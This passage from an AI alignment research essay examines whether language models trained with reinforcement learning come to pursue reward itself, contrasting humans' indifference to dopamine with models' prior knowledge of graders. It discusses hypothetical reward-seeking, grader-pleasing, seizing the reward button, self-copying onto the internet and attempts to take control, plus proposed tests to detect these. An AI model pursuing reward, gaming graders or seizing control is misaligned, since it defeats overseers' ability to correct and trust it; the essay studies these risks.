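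Another of Byrnes's examples seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* describes a machine that gives out cookies whenever some random thing happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. A person who likes cookies doesn't start to love wispy clouds. If they could open the machine and take the cookies without bad consequences, they would, and they would forget about the clouds. Here the learner skips an early event in the chain, the cloud, to get to a later one, the cookies.

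The two examples are consistent if the button corresponds to the cookies. The good deeds that persuade someone to press the button then correspond to the clouds, and the agent would drop them if it could press the button itself. But the person in the example liked cookies before they met the machine. The cookie example therefore can't settle the disputed question of whether an AI system comes to like its button, or the number at the end of the wire. In the same dialogue, an optimist objects that a language model in a recent experiment seemed to be trying to be harmless, even when it expected a future reward function to reward something else.

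Byrnes also considers hiding the button. The agent sends an email, the programmers pause it while they score the email, and the reward arrives when they restart it, so from the agent's point of view the reward directly follows sending the email. He expects sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself, as swallowing food does to a hungry person. He still thinks the plan would be dangerous, because he expects the agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power.

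Single-turn training of a language model resembles the version with the hidden button, since the policy sees nothing between its last token and the update. Byrnes's reasoning would suggest that the model comes to value writing good answers. But his agent learns continually and has a separate estimate of how good things are, which attaches value to whatever came just before the reward, and a policy gradient has no such step. A language model may also know from the start that a button probably exists.

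The end of the chain has further links that ordinary training can't tell apart. Redwood Research distinguishes a system that wants reward for the whole episode from one that wants each action to have a high return, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it:

return at step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the only reward is a final R and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the return at every step is R, so both systems behave identically in training. If a button press always came with the reward, a system whose goal was to get the button pressed would also behave the same way.

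Christiano thought this kind of ambiguity mattered little for safety. A system might care about the number used in the update, the number entered in the dataset, or something earlier that always matched them in training, but he thought these goals all tend to lead to the same attempt to take control. Byrnes's agent partly supports this view, because it would seize the button even though it doesn't care about the wire. An agent that wanted only to write good answers would have much less reason to seize the button, so the important boundary is probably somewhere before it.

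### An argument that needs no observation

The disanalogy argument can be repaired by replacing access with prior knowledge. The parts come from Turner's later note about pretraining, Christiano's remark that models will understand reward during training, and Byrnes's idea that whatever predicts a reward first keeps the credit for it. Putting them together in this form is original analysis:

1. An update can strengthen reasoning about reward only if the learner already does some reasoning of that kind.
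2. Language models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can reason about it from the first update.
3. People learn about dopamine, if at all, after most of their values have formed.
4. Therefore, people's indifference to dopamine is weak evidence about whether language models will come to pursue reward.

The argument about humans doesn't require a model to observe or control its reward. It only removes a reason to expect that language models won't pursue reward, and doesn't give a reason to expect that they will.

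How quickly training reinforces an approach depends on how likely the policy is to take it at the start. Suppose a single weight decides whether a policy aims at the grader or at the task itself. Let p be the probability that it aims at the grader, with log-odds equal to the weight, and let d be the amount by which doing so raises the average reward. The average policy gradient is then p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.05, the gradient is about 0.0005 when p is 1% and 0.008, or 16 times as large, when p is 20%. If p is zero, it stays zero however long training lasts. A real network has no single weight like this, but a child who has never heard of dopamine is in much the same position as the policy with p at zero.

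Pretraining may give a model more than the concept. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that when a language model learns to expect a certain letter in a certain context, it becomes more likely to write that letter. A model trained on text in which people work out how to please an examiner would therefore acquire some tendency to write such reasoning itself. People don't work like this. Someone who watches a stranger join a queue learns a fact about the stranger, and joins the queue only if they want what is at the end of it.

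But pretraining also supplies thoughts about finishing the job, helping the user and telling the truth. Byrnes himself uses the point about imitation to explain why today's language models seem basically nice. If the thoughts that come first keep the credit, these thoughts could keep it just as well as thoughts about reward. The repaired argument therefore works only if d is above zero often enough for reasoning about the grader to grow stronger relative to these other thoughts.

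Lukas Finnveden raised this issue in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thought a system could plausibly keep a goal of completing tasks if reward matched task completion almost perfectly, except in rare cases such as seizing control of the reward. He found this less plausible if small mismatches were always present, as with human raters, where a system could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater would like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training could favor a policy that earned slightly less. The late o3 checkpoint was more sensitive to beliefs about its grader, which fits Finnveden's expectation, though that experiment didn't test whether knowledge from pretraining was the cause.

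Neuroscientists know about dopamine and still don't pursue it, which is an obvious objection to the repaired argument. The usual answer is that their restraint has hardly been tested, because they have few ways to pursue dopamine. They can't set their dopamine to a chosen level, and electrodes require brain surgery.

This answer is not very good, because drugs give people a means of changing their reward, and many people could get them. Some people even take medicine to reduce their reward. Byrnes's examples are alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. These people have some control over their reward and use it to serve their other values.

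A better answer, based on the repaired argument, is that neuroscientists learned about dopamine too late. By then they already cared about food, friends and their work, and the argument predicts that knowledge acquired at that stage will have little effect. Turner's view and the repaired argument both predict their indifference, so observing it doesn't help us choose between them. We would need to observe a person who understood their reward signal from infancy, and there are no such people.

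Pleasure is a harder case for the repaired argument. Small children know that some things feel good, and can act on that knowledge long before they have careers or political opinions. If pleasure is close enough to reward, then people had the relevant concept early, but most still grew up to care about many other things. Anyone who relies on the repaired argument has to hold either that pleasure is too different from reward for this to be a counterexample, or that ordinary hedonism is stronger than people admit.

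With AI systems, researchers can at least try to vary the means and the timing. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that declined would have had the means, although it might have suspected a trick. To vary the timing, researchers could remove every text about graders and reward from one model's pretraining data, give it the same reinforcement learning as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, and compare how much each comes to seek reward. The filtering would be difficult because stories about exams, prizes and video games teach much the same idea.
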